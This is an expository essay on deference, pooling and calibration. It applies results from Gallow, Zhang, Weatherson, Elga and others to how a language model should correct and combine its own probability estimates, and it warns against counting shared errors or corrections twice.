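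You can trust an overconfident source, delegate to it and still improve on it, because trust and correction involve different credences. To decide whether to trust the source, you compare its probabilities with the credences you have before you hear from it. You then correct it using your updated credences, which include its report and what you know about its errors. If you copied the source exactly, you would have nothing to add to its report.

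Total Trust allows only limited overconfidence, and Alice is right at the limit. Her 75% forecasts are too high, but her 100% forecasts, which are always right, exactly make up for them. If it rained on only 18 of the 30 days when she said 75%, your credence in rain given a forecast of at least 75% would be 24/36, or 0.67, and Total Trust would fail. The same bet would then lose £192 if you let her decide, and you would be better off ignoring her.

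The trust must be restricted to rain. Suppose the same bet is void unless Alice says 75%. When she does, she expects to gain £3 from it, and you expect to lose £2. You wouldn't let her decide whether to take this bet, because it depends on her forecast as well as on the weather. If you trusted her about such bets too, you would have to copy her, because for an expert who isn't modest, trust on every question is equivalent to reflection. So you can treat Alice as an expert on rain without treating her as an expert on how reliable her own forecasts are.

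Local trust justifies local delegation for yes-or-no questions, such as whether it will rain. We can order the options from the best in dry weather to the best in wet weather, and each step from one option to the next is a bet of the kind just described. Whether the same holds for questions with more possible answers is still open. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that it does, and they have proved the converse.

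### A model's own first estimate

A model can stand in the same relation to the first probability it writes down. Let R(q) be that first estimate, and let C be the credence function the model has before it takes the estimate into account. The model can then have

C(q | R(q) = 0.90) = 0.75

without violating Self-Respect, because R and C are different functions. The 0.90 is a number in the model's output, which the model can read as it would read one of Alice's forecasts. It can lower the number to 0.75 and still regard its first estimates as a better guide than having no estimate at all.

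Whether a model should trust its raw estimates depends on the whole calibration curve. Suppose answers marked 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.97 are right 68%, 72%, 75% and 88% of the time, and the four kinds are equally common. Before looking at its estimate, the model has a credence of about 0.76 that an answer is right. A user who gains 1 from a right answer and loses 4 from a wrong one would lose 0.21 per question by relying on every answer and gain 0 by relying on none. If the model uses its raw estimates, the user relies on the answers marked 0.90 and 0.97 and gains 0.0375 per question. If it corrects them first, the user relies only on those marked 0.97 and gains 0.10. For this decision, using the raw estimates is better than ignoring them, but correcting them first gains nearly three times as much.

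A user who loses 19 from a wrong answer needs a credence above 0.95. If this user relied on the first estimates, they would accept the answers marked 0.97 and lose 1.40 on each on average, so they would do better to ignore the model. The model therefore can't totally trust its first estimates, even about the questions they answer. Total trust fails at the top of the scale because no higher, more accurate estimates make up for the overconfidence there, the way Alice's 100% forecasts made up for her 75% ones. Any overconfidence at the highest level a model uses causes the same failure. Total trust also fails at the bottom of the scale, where answers marked 0.60 are right 68% of the time, so a user with a threshold of 0.65 would lose by rejecting them.

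Recalibration repairs both faults, because the model's credence given a corrected estimate of 0.75 is 0.75, and the same holds at the other levels. The model can then rely on the corrected numbers for any decision that depends only on whether the answer is right. But the curve has to come from a source other than the first estimate, just as you couldn't get the 70% from Alice.

Trust depends on what the model believes about its estimates, not on how good they are. A model that wrongly believed its first estimates were perfectly calibrated would trust them completely and still be coherent. The record matters because it gives the model a reason to believe the 75%.

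The model's judgement that it is right 85% of the time is another report about its reliability. Deferring to both that judgement and the record is harder than deferring to either alone. If the 0.90 already allows for the doubts behind the 85%, lowering it because of those doubts would count them twice.

### Ranges, infinite cases and single credences

Sometimes a source gives a range instead of a number. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) represents such a source by a set of probability functions and uses a puzzle of Roger White's to show that copying fails here for a separate reason. You know that a coin is fair, and you have no idea whether some claim A is true, so your credence in A covers the whole range between 0 and 1. Jack, who knows whether A is true, writes "A" on one side of the coin and "not A" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. If the coin lands with "A"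 showing, it has landed heads exactly if A is true, so your credence in heads spreads from 0.5 to the whole range. The same happens if "not A" is showing. Since you can predict this, copying your later credences would require you to give up the 0.5 before the toss, though you know the coin is fair. Molinari's two versions of Total Trust for ranges let you keep the 0.5 and still defer to your better-informed self. At least the stronger version also permits deference to a modest expert.

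Most of these results assume a finite number of possible worlds. In *Deference and Infinite Frames*, Weatherson (2026) shows that without that assumption, the equivalence of trust and delegation can fail in both directions. In one of his cases, someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails. If that takes n flips, the expert learns only that it took at least n. For every whole number i, option i pays 2^i if there are more than i flips and nothing otherwise. When there are n flips, the expert rates option n as highly as any other, so it is a permissible choice, but it pays nothing because it requires more than n flips. An expert who always chooses this way always gets nothing, whereas any fixed option has an expected payoff of 2^i × 1/2^i, or 1. (Weatherson gives ½, but any positive number makes the point.) Weatherson proves that you totally trust this expert, even though you would be better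 off choosing for yourself.

That case needs unbounded payoffs and infinitely many options. Weatherson's other case needs neither, and in it you should delegate without totally trusting. This time the expert learns that there were at most n flips. Let X be 1 − 1/2^n if the coin lands tails on flip n, and 0 if it never lands tails. The expert's estimate of X is below 2/3 after any finite number of flips and reaches 2/3 only if the coin never lands tails. X is 0 in that case, so your estimate of X is 0 given that the expert's is at least 2/3. Total Trust fails, but only because of an event with probability 0, which doesn't affect the expected value of delegating.

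How much this matters depends on which idealisation one needs. Weatherson argues that we can't dismiss infinite cases just because we are finite, since a smooth curve is often a better idealisation of someone's credences than a list of a million values. He is less sure that cases with unlimited payoffs are useful. Such cases are remote from a calibration record, because a learned model that writes probabilities to two decimal places has only 101 possible reports about an answer, and the answer is either right or wrong.

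Another limit concerns how much of the expert's opinion one conditions on. The proof about Bob conditions on his entire credence function, whereas a calibration curve conditions on only one credence at a time. Gallow asks when these two kinds of deference differ, and starts from Haim Gaifman's example of three worlds arranged in a circle. In each world, the expert gives 0.5 to that world and 0.5 to the next, and you give all three 1/3. You can match each of the expert's credences individually. For instance, the expert has credence 0.5 that the actual world is 1 or 2 if it is 2 or 3, and given that it is 2 or 3, your credence that it is 1 or 2 is also 0.5. But you can't match the whole function, because it reveals which world is actual, and the expert gives that world only 0.5.

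In this example, matching the expert's every credence doesn't make it sensible to delegate to the expert. Suppose a quantity is worth 0, 1 and 2 in the three worlds. The expert's estimates of it in those worlds are then 0.5, 1.5 and 1. If the expert had to choose between this quantity and a sure 1.25, it would take the quantity only in the second world, and would get 1 there instead of 1.25.

Gallow proves that the two kinds of deference differ only in circles of this kind, with three or more worlds and exactly half the credence on the actual one. The example fails once each world is split in two according to the result of an unrelated coin toss. He concludes that philosophers can use the two formulations interchangeably. His theorem assumes, however, that one matches the expert's credence in every proposition, including propositions about the expert. A record of answers about treaties tests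 only a model's credences about treaties, so it can't support deference to the model's whole credence function.

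## Can a model defer to two estimates that disagree?

A model can't adopt both the credence it stated and the calibrated value for that credence when the two differ. If it stated 0.90 and the calibrated value is 0.75, it uses 0.75.

Deferring to two estimates is harder when they can vary separately. Suppose that after answering, the model rereads its working and estimates how likely this answer is to be right. Unlike the flat 85%, this self-estimate differs from answer to answer. Suppose also that the self-estimates have been scored and found to be calibrated. For the treaty answer, the self-estimate is 0.90 and the calibration curve gives 0.75. If the model had only one of these numbers, it should adopt that number. With both, the obvious compromise is to average them, which gives 0.825.

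### Why a fixed average fails

Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* (2018), proves that no coherent credence function can include this plan. His sources are two weather forecasters, Al and Bert, but the proof works for any two. Let A be the calibrated value and B the self-estimate. The plan requires four things of the model's credence function C:

- The estimates might differ, so C(A = B) < 1.
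- Given only the calibrated value, the model copies it: C(q | A = a) = a for every a.
- Given only the self-estimate, the model copies it: C(q | B = b) = b for every b.
- Given both, the model takes an average with fixed weights: C(q | A = a and B = b) = αa + βb, where α and β are positive and add up to 1.

Any three of these are compatible. All four together lead to a contradiction.

1. Suppose the model knows only that the calibrated value is a. Its credence in q is then the average of the credences it would have on learning the self-estimate too, which is αa + β × (the self-estimate it expects).
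2. That credence has to be a, so the self-estimate it expects must also be a.
3. By the same reasoning, if the model knows only that the self-estimate is b, the calibrated value it expects must be b.
4. From step 2, the expected value of A × B equals the expected value of A². From step 3, it equals the expected value of B².
5. The expected value of (A − B)² is the expected value of A², minus twice that of A × B, plus that of B². These cancel to 0.
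6. A square is never negative, so the model must be certain that A = B.

The problem lies in steps 2 and 3, which make each estimate an unbiased guide to the other. Imperfectly related quantities rarely behave like that. Very tall fathers have sons who are, on average, a little shorter than they are, and very tall sons have fathers who are, on average, a little shorter too. Likewise, when a model's self-estimate is unusually high, the best guess for its calibrated value is usually less extreme.

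Letting the weights vary with the reports doesn't help in an example from Gallow. A friend tells you that Al and Bert each gave a forecast of 1/3, but can't remember in either case whether it was for rain or for no rain. Each forecast of rain is therefore either 1/3 or 2/3. Suppose you copy Al when you know only his forecast, and copy both when they agree. If Al's forecast of rain is 1/3 and Bert's is 2/3, your credence in rain must be 1/3, because otherwise your credences across the cases where Al gives 1/3 wouldn't average to 1/3. The same reasoning applied to Bert requires a credence of 2/3. Whatever weights you use, you can avoid this contradiction only by giving zero credence to the possibility that they disagree in this way.

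Gallow would drop the requirement that you adopt each forecaster's forecast when it is the only one you hear. You could copy neither forecaster alone and still average their forecasts when you hear both. For instance, your credence in rain could be 5/12 when you know only that Al's forecast is 1/3. Or you could rank them, so that Al's forecast always overrides Bert's. In Gallow's example of this, if you heard only Bert's forecast and it was 1/3, your credence in rain would be 1/2.

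### Any value in between

Snow Zhang has shown that the problem also arises for rules other than averaging. In the version of her result that Weatherson discusses, the conditions conflict even if the model can use any rule that puts its credence strictly between two differing reports, provided that each source can report only finitely many values. In the abstract of *A Trilemma about Deference, Judgment Aggregation and Disagreement*, Zhang extends this to any finite number of experts.

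Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, prove the result for two experts by showing that any disagreement would require an endless rising sequence of reports. It is easier to see if one starts from the top. Let 0.97 be the highest value that either estimate ever takes, and suppose the self-estimate is 0.97. If the calibrated value might be lower, learning it would sometimes take the model below 0.97, and nothing could take it above 0.97 at other times. Its credence given the self-estimate alone would then be below 0.97, so it wouldn't be copying the self-estimate. To copy both estimates, it must be certain that when either is 0.97, the other is too. The same reasoning then applies to the next-highest value, and so on down the scale, until the estimates agree everywhere. (Total Trust is less strict, since the argument then forces agreement only at the highest and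 lowest values.)

Our model can't fully trust both estimates if it always settles between them. Its calibration curve runs from 0.68 to 0.88. If its self-estimates run from 0.60 to 0.97, a self-estimate of 0.97 always comes with a lower calibrated value, so the model ends up below 0.97. Wroński and Gyenis prove that under such a rule, you can fully trust a source whose range lies inside the other's, but not one whose range extends beyond the other's at either end. The model could therefore copy its calibrated values but not its self-estimates, even though both are calibrated. Wroński and Gyenis find it troubling that whether you can trust one expert should depend on which numbers another expert uses, and they suspect that exact copying is the wrong way to define trust.

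Even when you can't defer fully to two experts, you can come very close. In one of their examples, two experts disagree 4% of the time and you always average their reports. You can then defer exactly to one expert and come within 0.002 of deferring to the other. The theorems therefore have little practical effect when two estimates nearly always agree, but they matter more for a model whose estimates are often 15 points apart.

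### Guessing who knows more

Weatherson shows that Zhang's restriction to finitely many values is essential. Suppose someone draws three numbers, X, Y and Z, independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let q be the proposition that their sum is positive. Knowing only this, you have credence 0.5 in q. One expert knows X and the other knows X + Y. A fair coin toss determined which expert knows which, and you don't know the result.

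Each expert knows everything you know and more, so if you hear only one report, you should copy it. If you hear both, you would like to copy the expert who knows X + Y, because also knowing X would tell you nothing more about the sum. The reports give you some evidence about which expert that is.

Suppose the reports are 0.75 and 0.90. If the first expert knows only X, a credence of 0.75 means that X is 0.95. The second expert's 0.90 then means that X + Y is 1.28, so Y is 0.33. Neither number is unusual. If it is the other way round, X is 1.81 and X + Y is 0.67, which makes Y −1.14. This is a less likely pair of numbers, and the odds are about 5.9 to 1 that the expert who reported 0.90 is better informed. Your credence in q should therefore be

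0.86 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.75 = 0.88.

This value is strictly between the two reports, and the same method gives a value strictly between any two reports that differ. All the conditions in Zhang's theorem hold except the one about finitely many values.

The weights depend on both reports. Weatherson's formula for them simplifies to odds of

exp(1.5(u² − v²))

in favour of the expert whose report corresponds to u. Here u and v are the points below which a standard normal variable falls with the probabilities reported, so 0.90 corresponds to 1.28 and 0.75 to 0.67. In this model the report further from 0.5 always gets more weight, but how much more varies. Reports of 0.60 and 0.75 are also 15 points apart, yet the 0.75 gets a weight of only 0.64.

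If the experts could give only finitely many reports, there would be some value that only the better-informed one could give. On hearing it, you would know which expert was better informed and adopt that expert's credence. *Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson 2021) gives an example close to this. An urn holds 25 white and 25 black marbles, one of them secretly marked, and q is the proposition that the marked marble is white. One expert sees the marked marble among 20 and reports a credence rounded to the nearest tenth. The other sees it after someone has removed ten of the unmarked ones. If you don't know which expert is which, reports of 0.8 and 0.9 should move your credence to 0.897, almost equal to the higher report. Reports of 0.5 and 0.6 should move it to 0.561.

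### The same reports, different answers

The weight of 0.86 comes from the assumptions about who knows what, not from the expert's general merit. Before you heard the reports, each expert was equally likely to be the better informed. Under other assumptions, your credence can fall outside the range of the reports.

In another of Weatherson's examples, each expert sees a jar containing the marked marble and nine others. Between the two inspections, someone returns the other nine to the urn and draws a new nine at random. Each expert's credence in q is the proportion of white marbles in the jar. Apart from the marked marble, the jars have nothing in common except by chance, so the reports are independent given the truth about q. If the reports are y and z, your credence should be

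yz/(yz + (1 − y)(1 − z)).

In other words, you multiply the odds. Two reports of 0.9 give odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988, which is higher than either report. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this effect synergy. They object to averaging because it rules synergy out. Wroński and Gyenis add that multiplying the odds sometimes allows you to copy both experts individually, since the result needn't lie between their reports.

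Putting 0.90 and 0.75 into the formula gives odds of 9 × 3, or 27 to 1, which is a credence of 0.964. But this assumes a prior of 0.5, as with the urn. For any other prior, you have to divide the product by the prior odds, since each report already includes them. Our model's credence in an answer before seeing either estimate is about 0.76, so the prior odds are about 3.1 to 1. The combined odds are then about 8.6 to 1, for a credence just under 0.90. The calibrated value of 0.75 slightly lowers the result because it is slightly below the prior.

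The self-estimate must draw on something the stated credence leaves out. The calibration curve never goes above 0.88, so an estimate based only on the stated credence could not be right 90% of the time when it gives 0.90. Perhaps rereading catches slips in the working. If the self-estimate also takes account of everything in the stated credence, the model should adopt the 0.90, but if each draws on information the other lacks, the model should combine them. The model can't tell which is the case from the two numbers alone.

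### Experts and gurus

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, offers a useful distinction here. To treat an advisor as an expert is to copy the advisor's credence. To treat one as a guru is to copy the credence the advisor would have after learning whatever extra information you have. If the advisor's credence function is p and your extra information is X, treating the advisor as a guru means that

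C(q | the advisor has p) = p(q | X).

Elga imagines that he has been secretly seeding the clouds and that his weather forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain a 5% chance. His credence in rain should be whatever hers would be if she knew about the seeding, not 5%. He defers to her judgement, meaning how she responds to evidence, but not to her information. A drunk forecaster might have plenty of information and still not deserve this kind of deference. The distinction also applies to the forgotten spaghetti dinner, because you can defer to your later self's judgement while taking into account the memories you have now and will have lost by then.

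Once the model has a self-estimate, a calibration curve based only on the stated credence is in the forecaster's position. The curve doesn't take the self-estimate into account, so the model shouldn't copy the 0.75. It should use the proportion of its answers that were right when the stated credence and the self-estimate were both 0.90. If 168 out of 200 such answers were right, its credence in the treaty's date should be 0.84, with no need to choose weights. With a short record, it would have to estimate that proportion from a formula with fitted weights.

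Treating both sources as gurus removes the conflict in principle. Each source's credence would then be adjusted for the other's report, and if both adjustments were correct, the two credences would match. Weatherson notes that in models like his, experts who know each other's credences must agree, a result that goes back to Robert Aumann in 1976. He considers it an open question how to treat experts who know each other's opinions and still disagree, as real experts often do.

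Elga thinks experts and gurus are both rare. If his forecaster became confident that it would rain aubergines tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. Complete deference means following an advisor's opinion whatever it is, and hardly any real advisor deserves that. This supports Gallow's suspicion that we should drop the demand to copy both sources.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling

In practice people often combine probabilities with a fixed formula, which is called pooling. A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. A logarithmic pool is a weighted average of their log-odds, turned back into a probability. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool of y and z is

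√(yz)/(√(yz) + √((1 − y)(1 − z))).

For 0.90 and 0.75 the linear pool is 0.825. The logarithmic pool has odds of √27, or about 5.2 to 1, which is 0.839.

| How to combine 0.90 and 0.75 | Credence |
|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.825 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.839 |
| One source better informed, as in the three-number case | 0.878 |
| Independent evidence, prior of 0.76 | 0.896 |
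| Independent evidence, prior of 0.5 | 0.964 |

The pools differ more when one source is nearly certain. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which one expert forecasts 99.9% and another 50%. The linear pool is about 75% and the logarithmic pool about 97%. If the confident expert is calibrated, the higher figure makes more sense, because a forecast of 99.9% requires very strong evidence and the 50% is no evidence either way.

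Logarithmic pooling also has the advantage of giving the same result whether the model pools the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the model finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the treaty's date is wrong as if it is right. Updating the 0.90 and the 0.75 separately and then averaging gives 0.352, but averaging first and then updating gives 0.320. A logarithmic pool gives 0.342 in either order. Zhang's theorem still applies, however, because the logarithmic pool of two different reports lies strictly between them.

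Weatherson sees little use for either pool, even as a shortcut. When two experts share some of their evidence, he suggests a weighted average of the logarithmic pool and the product of the odds, with weights set by how much of the evidence is independent. If half of it is, and the prior is 0.5, reports of 0.90 and 0.75 give 0.5 × 0.839 + 0.5 × 0.964, or 0.90. This method came very close to the exact answers in his marble examples. But it requires estimating how much evidence the experts share, which someone using a standard pool doesn't have to do.

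### Underconfident averages

Averaging calibrated forecasts tends to produce an underconfident one. Suppose two calibrated forecasters with independent errors each give 0.8 or 0.2 to events that happen half the time overall. The expected results over 100 questions are as follows.

| Forecasts | Average | Questions | Events that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 0.8 | 34 | 32 |
| One of each | 0.5 | 32 | 16 |
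| Both 0.2 | 0.2 | 34 | 2 |

When the average is 0.8, the event happens 94% of the time. Each forecaster has evidence that the other lacks, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either forecast alone, but the average is no higher than if only one of them had made a forecast.

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that any weighted average of different calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated and too close to the overall frequency of the event. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, extend this to forecasts of any quantity and explain it in terms of variance. The more information a calibrated forecaster has, the more their forecasts vary from case to case. Forecasts that used all the information in two forecasts would therefore vary at least as much as the more varied of the two, while their average never varies more than that and usually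 varies less. Gallow's theorem follows from the same fact. If your credence after hearing both forecasters were always their average, you would have to consider the average calibrated, which it can't be.

The usual remedy is extremising, which moves the combined probability away from the middle. Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, describe a common version that multiplies the log-odds by a factor γ:

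t(p) = p^γ/(p^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

In the example above, a γ of 2 corrects the average perfectly. It turns odds of 4 to 1 (0.80) into 16 to 1 (0.94) and leaves 0.5 unchanged. Applied to the logarithmic pool of two reports, a γ of 2 gives exactly the product of their odds, so 0.90 and 0.75 again combine to give 0.964.

### When extremising makes matters worse

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) shows that the right amount of extremising depends on how much information the sources share. If the two forecasters in the table had identical evidence, they would always agree, and events they both gave 0.8 would happen 80% of the time. Any γ above 1 would then make a calibrated forecast overconfident.

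Extremising can also push a forecast in the wrong direction. Averaged forecasts are too close to the event's overall frequency, but the formula moves them away from 0.5 instead. Satopää and Ungar imagine a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence for rain, so the combined forecast should be higher than 30%, but the formula lowers it. For our model, the formula can raise a forecast that should be lowered, because most of the model's answers are right. Suppose an answer has a calibrated value of 0.72 and a self-estimate of 0.75, both below the prior of 0.76. If the two estimates rest on independent evidence, the model's credence should fall to 0.71, but the logarithmic pool with a γ of 2 raises it to 0.89.

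Peker and Wilkening try to avoid this by estimating the prior that the forecasters share. They ask each forecaster to predict the others' average forecast, then move the combined forecast away from the estimated prior instead of from 0.5. A model with a scored record can look up its overall accuracy. Peker and Wilkening also report that Lichtendahl and colleagues, who fitted their method to historical data, found that the average forecast often had to be made less extreme.

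Rescaling log-odds has helped one language-model forecaster and hurt another. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that averages many forecasts from language models, then adjusts the average by Platt scaling, which rescales the log-odds. The adjustment brought the system level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues multiplied the log-odds of a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 by √3, and its Brier score worsened by 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Averaging ten runs of the same forecaster improved the score by 6.6%. A factor that suits one system can harm another, so each system's factor should come from its own scored forecasts.

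The case for extremising also assumes that the separate forecasts are already calibrated. Suppose our model answers the treaty question twice, with 0.90 confidence each time. A γ of 2 would raise this to 0.988, as if the second run had brought new evidence. But if both runs rely on the same memory of the treaty, the second adds almost nothing. The model's 0.90 is also too high to begin with, since answers it gives at that confidence are right only 75% of the time.

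## How does the same overconfidence come to be counted twice?

If a model treats two answers from the same memory as independent, it counts that memory twice and its result is too confident. It can also correct twice for the same overconfidence, which usually makes the result too low. The examples below use invented numbers, and many use a simple calibration curve that halves the log-odds of the model's stated credence. Odds of 9 to 1 (a credence of 0.90) become 3 to 1 (0.75), as on the model's record.

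### Repeating a correction

After correcting 0.90 to 0.75, the model might put the 0.75 through the curve again. This gives 0.634, and two more rounds give 0.568 and 0.534. The results approach 0.5, even though the model gets this kind of question right three times in four.

Correcting a second time is a mistake because the calibration curve applies only to credences the model has not yet corrected. For answers stated at 0.90, one correction improves the average Brier score from 0.210 to 0.1875. A second correction worsens it to 0.201, and a third to 0.221, which is worse than making no correction.

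On this curve, repeated corrections make high credences too low and low credences too high. A claim stated at 0.10 moves correctly to 0.25, then wrongly to 0.366. The end point depends on the curve. The model's earlier curve ran from 68% for answers marked 0.60 to 88% for those marked 0.97. If we join its points with straight lines, four rounds of correction take both 0.60 and 0.97 to 0.71. That is too high for the weakest answers and much too low for the strongest, and a user could no longer tell them apart.

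### When to stop second-guessing

Roush recognises that her rule seems to lead to this regress. Once the model has moved to 0.75, the question of its reliability arises again for the new credence. She compares this to chronic self-doubt in people, which psychologists have linked to indecision, procrastination and anxiety, though not to lower intelligence.

Her solution is to recalibrate again only on new evidence about one's reliability. Ordinary conditioning works the same way. Someone who has updated on a witness's report may update again when a second witness speaks, but should not update on the first report twice.

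Each round of correction involves a different question. The first is how often the model is right when it states 0.90. The second is how often it is right when it has stated 0.90 and corrected this to 0.75. Answers that it originally stated at 0.75 aren't evidence about the second question. Roush thinks that people fall into the regress because the questions seem the same. She adds that each further round needs a narrower record than the last, so a person will run out of evidence quickly, perhaps after a single step.

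The record doesn't shrink in this way for a model with a fixed curve. The model lowers its confidence from 0.90 to 0.75 on every answer it states at 0.90, so the second question concerns the same answers as the first, and 75% of them are right. A second correction would change nothing, however much data there was. The model would have a reason to adjust its confidence again only if that rate changed. If users began asking harder questions and only 70% of these answers were right, the model should correct 0.90 to 0.70.

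David Hume thought that reason requires us to go on. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that we should doubt our first judgement because our faculties are fallible, then doubt our estimate of how fallible they are, and so on until "a total extinction of belief and evidence". (He also thought that human nature stops us from getting there.)

*Skepticism about Reasoning* (Roush, Allen and Herbert, 2012) identifies two gaps in Hume's argument. First, an endless series of reductions need not end at zero. If successive doubts lower a credence of 0.90 by 0.10, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, it never falls below 0.70. Second, a further doubt need not lower the credence at all. If I doubt my reasons for doubting myself, I should perhaps regain some confidence, and the mere possibility of an error doesn't tell me whether my credence is too high or too low. The paper reconstructs Hume's argument in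 three ways, one of which uses recalibration, and concludes each time that the outcome depends on facts about the particular case.

Roush and colleagues also discuss a general rule for self-doubt, from John Vickers, that leads to a contradiction. The rule requires your credence in any proposition to fall if you suppose that your reason is weak. But if the proposition is that your reason is weak, your credence in it, supposing it is true, has to be 1, which can't be lower than it was before. Vickers tried to avoid the problem by spreading the doubts over time, but Roush and colleagues derive almost the same contradiction from the new version. A workable rule has to specify which piece of reasoning is in doubt. A calibration curve does this because it covers one kind of report.

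In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, Millican rejects Hume's starting point and argues that reason doesn't oblige us to keep correcting ourselves.

There is always some chance that the correction itself went wrong, but this rarely matters much. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model read the wrong row of its calibration table, and that in that case its answers are right 76% of the time, which is its overall accuracy. Its credence should then be 0.99 × 0.75 + 0.01 × 0.76, or 0.7501. Multiplying 0.75 by 0.99 to get 0.7425 would be wrong, because that assumes the answer is false whenever the model has misread the table. Repeating that multiplication for each new doubt would eventually push any credence toward 0.

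### Discounting a report that is already cautious

If a model corrects for its own overconfidence before stating a number, a user can unknowingly repeat the correction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Egan and Elga's case of a man with a failing memory who believes a student is called Sarah. Taking his memory into account lowers his credence from 0.99 to 0.90. He then overhears someone calling her Kate. If this is ten times as likely when her name isn't Sarah, his credence should fall from 0.90 to 0.47. Had he ignored the evidence about his memory and started at 0.99, it would have fallen only to 0.91.

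His poor memory has now had its full effect, so he would be counting it twice if he lowered the 0.47 because of it. The encyclopedia's objection is that this treatment doesn't explain how the evidence about his memory gets him from 0.99 to 0.90. Anyone who hears only the 0.90 also can't tell whether it is his first impression or the result of his doubts.

The same problem can arise when a model's instructions change. Suppose its developers fit the halving curve to answers it gave without much reflection, and 75% of the answers it stated at 0.90 were right. They then tell it to consider how it might be wrong before it gives a probability, and it now states 0.80 for those same answers. The right correction is from 0.80 to 0.75, but the old curve gives 0.667. A user who gains 2 from a right answer and loses 5 from a wrong one should rely on answers with a credence above 0.714. This user would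 gain 0.25 per answer on average by relying on these, but would reject them if they used the old curve.

If the model had fully corrected itself and stated 0.75, the old curve would have lowered that to 0.634, the same result as applying the curve twice.

The result is too high if the mismatch goes the other way. A curve that multiplies log-odds by 0.79 suits the new, cautious reports, since it turns 0.80 into 0.75. But if the developers removed the instruction and kept this curve, an answer stated at 0.90 would be lowered only to 0.85.

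The user therefore doesn't need to know how much self-doubt a report contains, as long as the model produced it in the same way as the reports in the record. The curve corrects whatever overconfidence is left. After a change of instructions, 100 scored answers at 0.80 would usually show that the old curve no longer fits. The curve's prediction of 66.7% correct is 8 points below the true 75%, while chance typically moves the score by about 4 points.

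Discounting twice can bring a report closer to the truth. Say the model's first impression was 0.95, and it stated 0.90 because it thought it was 5 points overconfident. Subtracting the same 5 points again gives 0.85, which is closer to the 75% of its 0.90 answers that were right on the record. But this helps only because the model underestimated its overconfidence. If its answers at 0.90 had been right 90% of the time, the second subtraction would have made its report 5 points too low.

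### Treating shared errors as independent

Suppose the model is asked whether the treaty dates from 1648, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The model answers yes twice, at 0.90 each time, and the curve correctly lowers each answer to 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. If the two answers were independent, we could multiply their odds to get 9 to 1, which is a credence of 0.90. Combining them would therefore restore all the confidence that the curve removed.

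If the second reading is a copy of the first, the right credence is still 0.75, not 0.90. Most repeated readings probably fall in between, because they share some errors but not others. For equally reliable readings, a simple model gives the size of the adjustment.

Suppose each reading is based on a signal, a number that tends to be higher when the claim is true. Each signal is normally distributed with variance s², and its mean is m if the claim is true and −m if it is false. Let r be the correlation between the two signals among true claims alone or among false claims alone, which measures how strongly their errors are correlated.

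1. From the ratio of the two normal curves, a single signal x changes the log-odds by 2mx/s².
2. The difference between the two signals averages 0 whether the claim is true or false. For normal signals with equal variances, it is also independent of their sum. All of the evidence is therefore in the sum.
3. The sum averages 2m if the claim is true and −2m if it is false, and its variance is 2s²(1 + r).
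4. Applying the rule in step 1 to the sum gives a change in log-odds of 2m(x₁ + x₂)/(s²(1 + r)).
5. Adding the two separate changes from step 1 would give 2m(x₁ + x₂)/s². The correct change is this total divided by 1 + r.

Each 0.75 has log-odds of 1.10, and the two sum to 2.20. With r at 0.8, dividing that sum by 1 + r, or 1.8, gives 1.22, which is a credence of 0.772.

| Correlation between the errors | Credence from two readings of 0.75 |
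|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.900 |
| 0.2 | 0.862 |
| 0.5 | 0.812 |
| 0.8 | 0.772 |
| 1 (a copy) | 0.750 |

This amounts to extremising the logarithmic pool of the two readings by a factor γ of 2/(1 + r). The factor is 2 for independent readings, about 1.11 when r is 0.8, and 1 when one reading is a copy of the other.

For n readings with the same correlation r between every pair, the divisor is 1 + (n − 1)r. With r = 0.8, ten readings of 0.75 give a credence of 0.792, and more readings would never raise it above 0.80. If we treated the ten readings as independent, the odds would be 59,049 to 1, so asking the model repeatedly could produce near certainty from a memory that is right three times in four.

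The correlation r should be measured separately among true claims and among false claims. Two good readings also agree because both follow the truth, and this agreement isn't an error. For example, if half of the claims are true and each signal's averages for true and false claims are two standard deviations apart, readings with independent errors will have an overall correlation of 0.5. Someone who used that figure for r would get 0.812 from two readings of 0.75 instead of 0.90, which this time would be too low.

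The formula also assumes that the readings are equally reliable. If one is much weaker than the other and shares most of its errors, the weaker reading's correct weight can be negative. With r at 0.8, this happens when the weaker reading separates true claims from false ones only half as well as the stronger. A high value of the weaker reading then mostly indicates that the shared error is high, which is a reason to lower the stronger reading.

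### Counting a shared prior twice

Two estimates with independent errors can still share information, because both may start from the same prior. So far the prior was 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, so counting it twice made no difference. Now suppose that 60% of such claims are true, and that two reports each raise this probability to 0.75 using separate evidence. The prior odds are 1.5 to 1 and the reported odds are 3 to 1, so each report's evidence doubles the odds. Combining the prior with both pieces of evidence gives odds of 1.5 × 2 × 2, or 6 to 1, for a credence of 0.857. Multiplying the reported odds would again give 9 to 1, for a credence of 0.90, which is too high because it counts the prior twice.

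With more than two reports, one has to divide the product of their odds by the prior odds once for every report after the first. Otherwise even uninformed reports seem to support each other. If five people who know nothing about the claim beyond its base rate each report that rate, 0.60, multiplying their odds without this correction gives a probability of 0.88.

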